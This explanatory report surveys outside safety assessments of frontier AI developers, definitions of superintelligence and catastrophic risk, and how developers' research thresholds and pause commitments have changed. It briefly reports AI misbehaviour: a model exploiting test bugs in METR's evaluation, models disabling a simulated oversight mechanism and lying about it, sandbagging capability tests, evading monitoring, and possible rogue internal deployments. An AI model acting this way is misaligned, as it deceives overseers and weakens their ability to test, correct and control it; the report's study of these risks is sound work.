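# Safety assessments of advanced AI developers and how they treat the risk from superintelligence

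## What is a safety assessment of an AI developer, and who publishes them?

A safety assessment of an AI developer is an outsider's published judgement of how well a company manages the dangers of the AI it builds. These dangers include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. "Developer" here means a company that makes the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in most assessments, and some assessors also cover Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

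Much of what assessors judge concerns AI that nobody has built yet. The extreme case is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Assessors can't test it in advance, so they have to look at the company's plans and promises, and at who inside the company has the power to stop development.

### Model tests, company documents and outside assessments

An assessment of a developer is different from a test of one of its models and from the documents the developer publishes about itself.

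A model test measures what one model can do or tends to do. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and to its raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend,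 and concluded that the model did not reach the level of self-improvement ability that OpenAI's own rules call "Critical". METR also commented on OpenAI's practices, such as its monitoring of models used inside the company, but the tests measured capability and did not cover who at OpenAI could have blocked the release.

Some answers to that question should be in the company's safety framework, where it lists the severe risks it tracks and states what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. The longest-running example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first issued on 19 September 2023. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It has sections on governance, the risk reports Anthropic publishes, and how Anthropic selects outside reviewers for those reports and what access they get.

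A risk report applies the framework to real models. Anthropic's first, from February 2026, set out to assess how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the company's safeguards. The second is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, and its longest argument concerns misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic builds that argument from numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's guide to the report, lists the other two threat models as automated research and chemical or biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings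 from "very low" to "low". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the transparency that risk reports bring but noted that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

An outside assessment evaluates the company, so it can find problems that testing a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cannot. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers using public documents, benchmark results and the companies' survey answers. Their advice to OpenAI included removing its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the company's threat models.

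A company can look quite different depending on which assessment one reads. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores frameworks at face value, so breaking a commitment does not lower a company's score. The study gives the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

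### From the first frameworks to the first scorecards

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a safety framework in 2023. According to the dates in METR's *Updates*, it published its outline of such policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic issued the first actual policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the three companies' policies were the only detailed ones when governments and companies met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

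Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, agreeing to evaluate their models for severe risks, put the necessary safeguards in place, and publish frameworks describing how they would do this. Four more companies have joined since. Twelve companies published frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had published none when they did their scoring: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

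METR has kept a survey of what the frameworks contain, and the update of 9 December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers all twelve. It sorts their contents into nine elements and counts how many frameworks include each:

| Element | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, internal or external | 12 |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 |
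| Security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The elements that every company includes, such as a plan to update the document, are also the ones that constrain it least. A condition for halting development could constrain a company much more, and four companies had none. The survey is descriptive, so it counts a vague sentence the same as a firm one. It marks all twelve frameworks as covering accountability, but SaferAI gave seven of the same twelve companies a zero for the involvement of internal auditors.

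The survey also lists the threats each framework covers. Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, matters for superintelligence because it could speed up progress sharply. Only six of the twelve frameworks listed it: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. At that date, Meta's framework covered only biological, chemical and cyber threats, and G42's covered only biological and cyber threats.

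Once there were documents to compare, outside organizations began to score them. SaferAI issued its first ratings in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute dates its first Index, which covered six companies, to November 2024.

### The main assessors

Most of the assessors produce a scorecard, but METR does not. It tests models and has begun to assess the companies themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust. The report does not rank the four companies, and METR deliberately avoided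 inviting comparisons between them, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

METR's newest assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers only Anthropic and examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free access to models.

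| Assessor | What it judges | Evidence | Who judges | Result | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Safety practices of nine developers, on 37 indicators | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026 | Seven outside experts | Letter grades | First edition November 2024, latest July 2026 |
| SaferAI | Safety frameworks of twelve developers, on 65 criteria | The text of the frameworks | Stelling and colleagues: two score, two review | Percentages | First ratings October 2024; latest scoring closed before February 2026 |
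| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general, beyond frameworks | Public information | Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher | Percentages | Launched 2024; a running website without editions |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | How much developers disclose about their models | Public documents and developers' disclosures | Academics led from Stanford | Score out of 100 | First edition October 2023, third December 2025 |
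| METR | Loss-of-control risk and automated research inside companies | Internal models and non-public information | METR's staff | Written report, no score | Four-company report on February–March 2026; latest METR assessment 5 November 2026 |

Smaller efforts include one from the University of California, Berkeley, which evaluated several developers' risk management in April 2026, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

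The evidence column is probably more informative than the result column. SaferAI assesses only frameworks, so good safety work that a company leaves out of its framework cannot raise its score. The Transparency Index measures disclosure, so a company could in principle score well by fully describing poor practices.

### Terms the assessors share

Assessors and developers use the term "dangerous capability evaluation" for a test of whether a model could do something severely harmful, or help a person do it. For example, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons, and separately measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Such a test is informative only if the testers try hard to get the model's best performance. Otherwise, a low score may reflect their lack of effort rather than the model's lack of ability.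 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that even careful tests can mislead, because models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. METR encountered such exploitation of loopholes with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each risk it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice (someone with basic technical training) in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether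 or not it plans to release the model. Most companies define their thresholds qualitatively, so someone has to judge, for example, whether a model's help is "meaningful". xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. It matters because a company's strongest model may be one that outsiders have never seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had disclosed such a model, more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. A test at public launch comes too late to catch harm from a model the company is already using on its own code and research. METR therefore designed its four-company exercise to repeat periodically, regardless of release dates.

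Third-party audit is the term people use most loosely. Strictly, it means that an independent body checks a company against a stated standard, with enough access to verify the company's claims and enough freedom to publish its findings. Little of the work so far meets that description. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything. In June 2026 it attached a similar warning to its GPT-5.6 Sol results, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the risk report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it asked for no redactions. But readers cannot tell how many critical reviews a veto might have stopped elsewhere.

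On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also said that evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

### Why anyone assesses developers

Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators access because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An outsider who has seen the evidence can at least report whether the company's conclusions follow from it.

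Those who work from public documents have other reasons. Stelling and colleagues give several, including the pressure that assessments put on companies' reputations. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where their standing affects hiring or relations with regulators. This seems plausible for AI companies, which compete hard for a small pool of researchers, some of whom care a lot about safety. But Stelling and colleagues concede that the same pressure might lead a company to write strong commitments mainly to look good.

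Comparing developers makes it harder for a company to call a measure impractical when a competitor has adopted it. Eight companies have written down conditions under which they would halt development, so the remaining four can hardly argue that no business could do so. Detailed scores also give a company's safety staff something specific to take to management, and repeated scoring shows when a company quietly weakens a promise.

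Safety assessments can also help outsiders who have to make decisions about these companies. An investor may want to know how exposed a company is to an AI-related disaster, and a business that builds a product on another company's model may inherit legal or operational risks from it. Regulators have the most direct use for the findings, now that the European Union and California have written safety frameworks into their rules. A criterion-by-criterion assessment can help them see where a company's framework falls short of the law, and where nearly every company has the same gap and the law may need to be stricter.

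## How do the assessments define superintelligence and catastrophic risk?

Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe what an AI system can do, while catastrophic risk and existential risk describe how much harm it could cause. Loss of control falls into neither group, because it describes a situation that may or may not end in deaths. Assessors and developers define these terms differently, and some don't define them at all.

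### Definitions of ability

AGI usually means AI that is about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines it as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

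*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a finer scale. It compares a system with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system at the 50th percentile is "competent", one at the 90th is "expert" and one at the 99th is "virtuoso". The paper reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms everyone. It rates breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being general.

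DeepMind's safety team published a plan for AGI in April 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the plan defines AGI as a system at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults. That is one level below superintelligence on the 2023 scale, so the plan's arguments may not apply to a system that outperforms all humans.

The AI Safety Index has no such levels. Its indicator for existential safety strategy assumes that the companies aim to build "AGI/superintelligence", and its existential safety domain covers future systems that "could match or exceed human capabilities". Grouping these systems together makes grading easier, but a company could have a decent plan for the weaker ones and none for the stronger ones, and its grade wouldn't show this. The difference matters because a safety plan can rely on people to check much of the work of an AI that is about as good as a skilled researcher,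 but people often can't check the work of one that is far better than any person. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the Institute organized, uses a stricter definition: AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

### Definitions of harm

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of damage that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Chinese regulators used similar language in 2025, when they called for preventing loss of control that "could threaten the survival and development of humanity". A catastrophic risk usually involves less harm, but definitions differ greatly on how much less.

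SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, has one of the most precise definitions of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

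Some developers have set numbers of their own, which Stelling and colleagues quote in SaferAI's study of safety frameworks.

| Definition | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident, with listed kinds of conduct |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
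| OpenAI's framework, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the figure itself |
| EU Code of Practice, "systemic risk" | No number | No number | Four named risks |

If someone used a model to make a chemical weapon that killed 500 people and did little other damage, the attack would be a catastrophe under SB 53 and xAI's framework but would fall short of OpenAI's "severe harm".

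SB 53's condition that the harm must occur in a single incident also excludes many harms. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths by suicide, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Even if courts upheld every claim, these deaths would probably not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because they occurred one at a time in separate conversations. One reviewer on the Index panel criticized this sort of gap, calling the usual focus of developers' risk assessments "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

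The European Union uses the term "systemic risk". The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A framework text published by METR (2025) is worded much like the Act. It covers large-scale harm to people's health and safety, to their fundamental rights or to society as a whole, if a developer could reasonably foresee it. Including fundamental rights makes this definition much broader than California's. For example, a model that manipulated voters on a large scale would pose a systemic risk even if it killed nobody and destroyed no property.

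Stelling and colleagues write repeatedly of "catastrophic risks", but their glossary doesn't define the term. They list the dangers they expect a framework to cover, and the list closely matches the EU's four. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, likewise explains catastrophic risk through examples: chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a comparison published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the developers' own frameworks often leave the definition of risk implicit. This may be why both papers rely on examples.

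SaferAI defines risk tolerance as the most risk a company is willing to accept. Ideally a company would state it as probability times severity, for example less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve companies in the study does so. OpenAI has a figure for severe harm, but it has not said what probability of such harm it would accept.

Multiplying the chance of an incident by the number of deaths also shows why some people treat existential risk separately. A 10% yearly chance of an incident that kills 50 people comes to five expected deaths a year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 8,000. But nobody knows how to tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance here, so the result depends almost entirely on a guess. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction through loss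 of control plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This can be active, when the AI's own behaviour undermines oversight, or passive, when people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they no longer control the outcome. They focus mainly on the active form.

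Anthropic defines "sabotage and loss of control" by the model's goals. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, uses the term for models that "develop and pursue goals autonomously that conflict with their developers' intentions" or with users' interests. A model that pursued such a goal for an hour before an engineer switched it off would fit this definition but not the *International AI Safety Report*'s, because the engineer regained control easily.

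The Index's existential safety domain also covers dangers outside both definitions. For instance, under this domain companies should have protocols to stop insiders from using superintelligent systems to seize political power, which insiders could do while the AI remained under human control.

### What assessors measure instead

Assessors look for signs that superintelligence is coming, or that people would be unable to handle it, rather than for superintelligence itself. The main signs they use are automated AI research, loss of control and deceptive behaviour.

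The argument from automated research is that if AI systems do enough of the work of building AI, each new model will arrive sooner and speed up work on the next. Abilities could then go from roughly human to far beyond human before anyone has worked out how to control the systems. Bengio and colleagues include this among the plausible paths to 2030, alongside steady progress and a plateau.

The inference from AI doing the research to AI speeding it up is weak, because the work left to people limits the speedup. If an AI does 60% of the research instantly and people do the remaining 40% at their old pace, research takes 40% of the time it used to, so it goes 2.5 times as fast, however capable the AI is. If the AI does 80%, research goes five times as fast, and at 90%, ten times. Experiments also need computing time, which a clever researcher can use less of but not eliminate, and good ideas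 may get harder to find. The proxy can also understate how close a company is to superintelligence, because the company might get there mainly through larger training runs, without its models ever doing most of the research.

Loss of control is a proxy for the risk from superintelligence, which people fear largely because they might be unable to stop it. If a company's oversight wouldn't hold against today's models, it is very unlikely to hold against far more capable ones. Bengio and colleagues say that active loss of control requires an AI system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how critical the systems around the AI are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do.

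But this means the risk doesn't follow ability closely. A mediocre model with broad permissions in a power grid could be more dangerous than a brilliant one in a sealed test environment. Bengio and colleagues also concede that there is too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour of current models would lead to loss of control in more capable ones. Cohere, a Canadian developer, goes further and leaves autonomy and self-replication out of its framework, arguing that studies of these risks often lack clear threat models and mature methods. That criticism of the research is fair, but it seems a poor reason to leave the risks out. In early 2026 METR found it plausible that AI agents inside four large developers could start small rogue deployments.

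A model that can deceive its testers undermines every other test, and a superintelligent model would presumably be very good at deception. Bengio and colleagues define deception by its effects, as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others", so an assessor doesn't have to decide whether the AI has intentions in the human sense. Researchers have produced simple cases in the laboratory. Some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

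These results are easy to overinterpret. The researchers were trying to provoke such behaviour, and models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught. Deception in this sense also requires little ability and no plan. In one experiment, training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate.

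Missing real deception is probably worse than detecting it where there is none. A test that finds no deception is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it. More capable models can hide more, so a clean result is weaker evidence for the systems people worry about most. Penalizing deception in training doesn't solve this, because models may then learn to evade the monitoring.

The proxies also overlap. Stelling and colleagues count automated AI research as a type of loss-of-control risk, and Google DeepMind moved it into the misalignment section of its framework in April 2026. A company credited with covering loss of control may therefore have thought hard about models that escape oversight, or only about models that speed up research.

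### A worked example

Take a model that can do most of a developer's research and has harmed nobody.

The model might rank as a virtuoso, or even superhuman, at AI research on the *Levels of AGI* scale, but it wouldn't be AGI, let alone superintelligence, unless it were also very good at a wide range of other work. The same is true under the definitions from Bengio and colleagues and from OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's framework has a more direct test. Its threshold for self-improvement is met when developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the arithmetic above, the model would have to do about 80% of the work to meet that threshold, so a model that does "most" of the work could fall short, since "most" could mean 60%.

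SB 53 concerns risks, so a model that has caused no harm so far could still pose a catastrophic risk under the law. But research is not among the kinds of conduct the law lists, so the model would pose such a risk only if there were a foreseeable and material chance that it would, for example, evade its developer's control and contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The developer has to make that judgement first. The EU Code is more likely to apply, because it names autonomously creating or improving AI models as a possible source of loss of control.

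For Bengio and colleagues, the model would have some of the capabilities that loss of control requires. It would also be working in a sensitive setting, since they mention AI research and development alongside critical infrastructure. They would have grounds for concern, but the case would not amount to a loss-of-control scenario because it would be unknown whether the model had any propensity to undermine oversight.

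SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute assess companies, so they wouldn't classify the model. SaferAI's score would stay the same unless the company rewrote its framework. The Index panel would ask whether the company could detect misalignment in such a model, and under what conditions it would halt development. The panel might well become harsher. In 2026, several reviewers already described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly improves itself.

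### What this does to comparisons

A legal threshold like SB 53's is defined by deaths, injuries and dollar losses, while the Index's existential safety grade measures how ready companies are for systems that do not yet exist. A company can therefore comply with the law and fail on existential safety without either judgement being wrong.

Assessments of catastrophic risk can rank the same companies in opposite order. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for describing its risk tolerance, because it is one of the few developers to put a number on the harm it wants to prevent. They gave Google DeepMind 10% because it left "severe harm" undefined. On existential safety, however, the Index panel gave xAI an F and Google DeepMind a D, the third-best result of the nine companies. Which of the two takes catastrophic risk more seriously depends on whether a stated limit on deaths counts for more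 than research on controlling future systems.

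## What do developers promise to do as AI approaches superintelligence?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set a threshold for automated AI research, but not for superintelligence itself. The table compares the provisions on automated research or loss of control in five developers' safety frameworks.

| Developer and framework | Threshold | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Models could replace the company's research staff, or automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress | More logging, security work and alignment testing, plus a risk report, but no automatic halt | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and an outside trust must also approve if competitors' risks play a major role in the case |
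| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "Critical" self-improvement: a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards must be in place during development | Company leadership, which can override the internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Automated AI research, which the company treats as a misalignment risk | No commitment to put development on hold | Unclear whether anyone can halt deployment without the executives |
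| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Provisions on loss of control | "Develop with Mitigations", where the earlier framework had "Stop" | Meta, with no auditing mechanism |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Benchmark scores, with no results on AI research | No procedure that ties a crossed threshold to a release decision | xAI, at its own discretion |

The AI Safety Index panel's evidence predates version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents like its Frontier Compliance Framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

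OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, which implies that OpenAI must stop work on a model if it has no adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework again.

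OpenAI is also trying to automate AI research, a capability that its own framework treats as dangerous. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists three main goals for the company, and the first involves building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to stay part of the self-improvement loop. This isn't necessarily inconsistent with the framework, but it makes it important who has the authority to stop the work.

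The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body within Google DeepMind, if any, could halt deployment independently of the executives. It told Meta to set up a way to audit its framework. It considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because nothing connects a breach to a decision about release.

### Anthropic's research threshold, step by step

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has.

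Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out two ways to reach the threshold, here called replacement and acceleration. Replacement means that the models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would meet the threshold.

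Anthropic's criterion for acceleration has three parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at twice both the rate it would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. Third, the trend must look likely to speed up further if it continues.

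"Double" here means two years of progress in one year. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers train with three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling what each researcher gets done would not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

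Anthropic has changed the definition several times. In early 2025 it had one threshold for automating entry-level research work and another for a dramatic acceleration. Version 3.0 replaced these in February 2026 with a test based on compressing two years of progress into one, and in April Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities. Version 3.4 settled how to treat cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is steady or slowing.

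Suppose a chip shortage would halve the rate of AI progress, but AI tools double it back to the old rate. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because there could be a strong argument that progress will continue on its existing trend rather than accelerate. This makes sense if the aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. But a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research, with all the problems of checking that work, and remain below the threshold.

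Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy has two lists of measures. What Anthropic plans to do itself includes:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems then search for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- systematic tests of its models' behaviour, including tests of whether its own auditing methods work;
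- internal attacks on its safeguards that find more weaknesses than the participants in its bug bounty programme do;
- risk reports on all of this, with at least one disinterested outside reviewer.

The other list sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and it is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should argue the same for malicious insiders, which Anthropic expects to require controls that bind even the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. By then, AI may have done much of the analysis behind that argument, so Anthropic wants the developer to consider whether its models have manipulated the evidence.

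Anthropic says it expects to lead the industry in such practices but can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced on its own. Meeting the threshold therefore doesn't automatically stop development or deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints board members, what they decided.

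Anthropic's policy places some checks on the chief executive and the officer. At least 200 employees see the full risk report and could object. The trust can request an outside review of the report and must approve the reviewers. The chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy, but only the board can adopt them. But the policy gives no outsider a veto over a model, and the trust's approval is required only when Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with its competitors.

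### How the pause commitments changed

Anthropic's original promise, made in September 2023, was simpler. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public promise not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The promise depended little on what competitors did. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the research centre GovAI, that the 2023 text allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor whose reckless scaling was about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

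Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. It said it might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

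Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations.

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until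 it matches their safety. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

This doesn't cover the case where a careless rival is close behind, which Anthropic itself considers likely enough to prepare for. The commitment to match the others depends on strong evidence about all of them, so one careless rival, or perhaps just a secretive one, cancels that commitment too. And because OpenAI is openly building an automated researcher, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it is alone in the lead.

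Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and it says it would strongly consider doing so. Having this in writing is useful, but any company is already free to pause.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold of the time, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. Its stated reason was the collective action problem a developer faces when it acts alone. It had also just published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6, without conceding that the old policy required one. So I wouldn't infer that Anthropic was dodging a requirement, but the timing was awkward because the promise changed shortly before it might have become burdensome.

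The other developers moved in the same direction. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" development if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025, the company added that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but, as Williams and colleagues note, kept the idea that some safeguards do much less good if other developers don't use them. The current version has no commitment to put development on hold.

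Meta's framework of February 2025 set "Stop" as the response to its highest level of risk, critical. In the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the response is now "Develop with Mitigations". The critical level was already hard to reach under the 2025 framework, because a model qualified only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". A second model with the same ability could therefore keep both from qualifying.

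OpenAI originally said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 it added a clause under which it may lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

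Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the Index panel concluded that all four companies had weakened or eliminated their commitments to pause and undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

### The case against stopping alone

Developers argue that a company that stops by itself may make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and its influence on policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that delay would mean losing benefits, for example in medicine. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible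 and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely.

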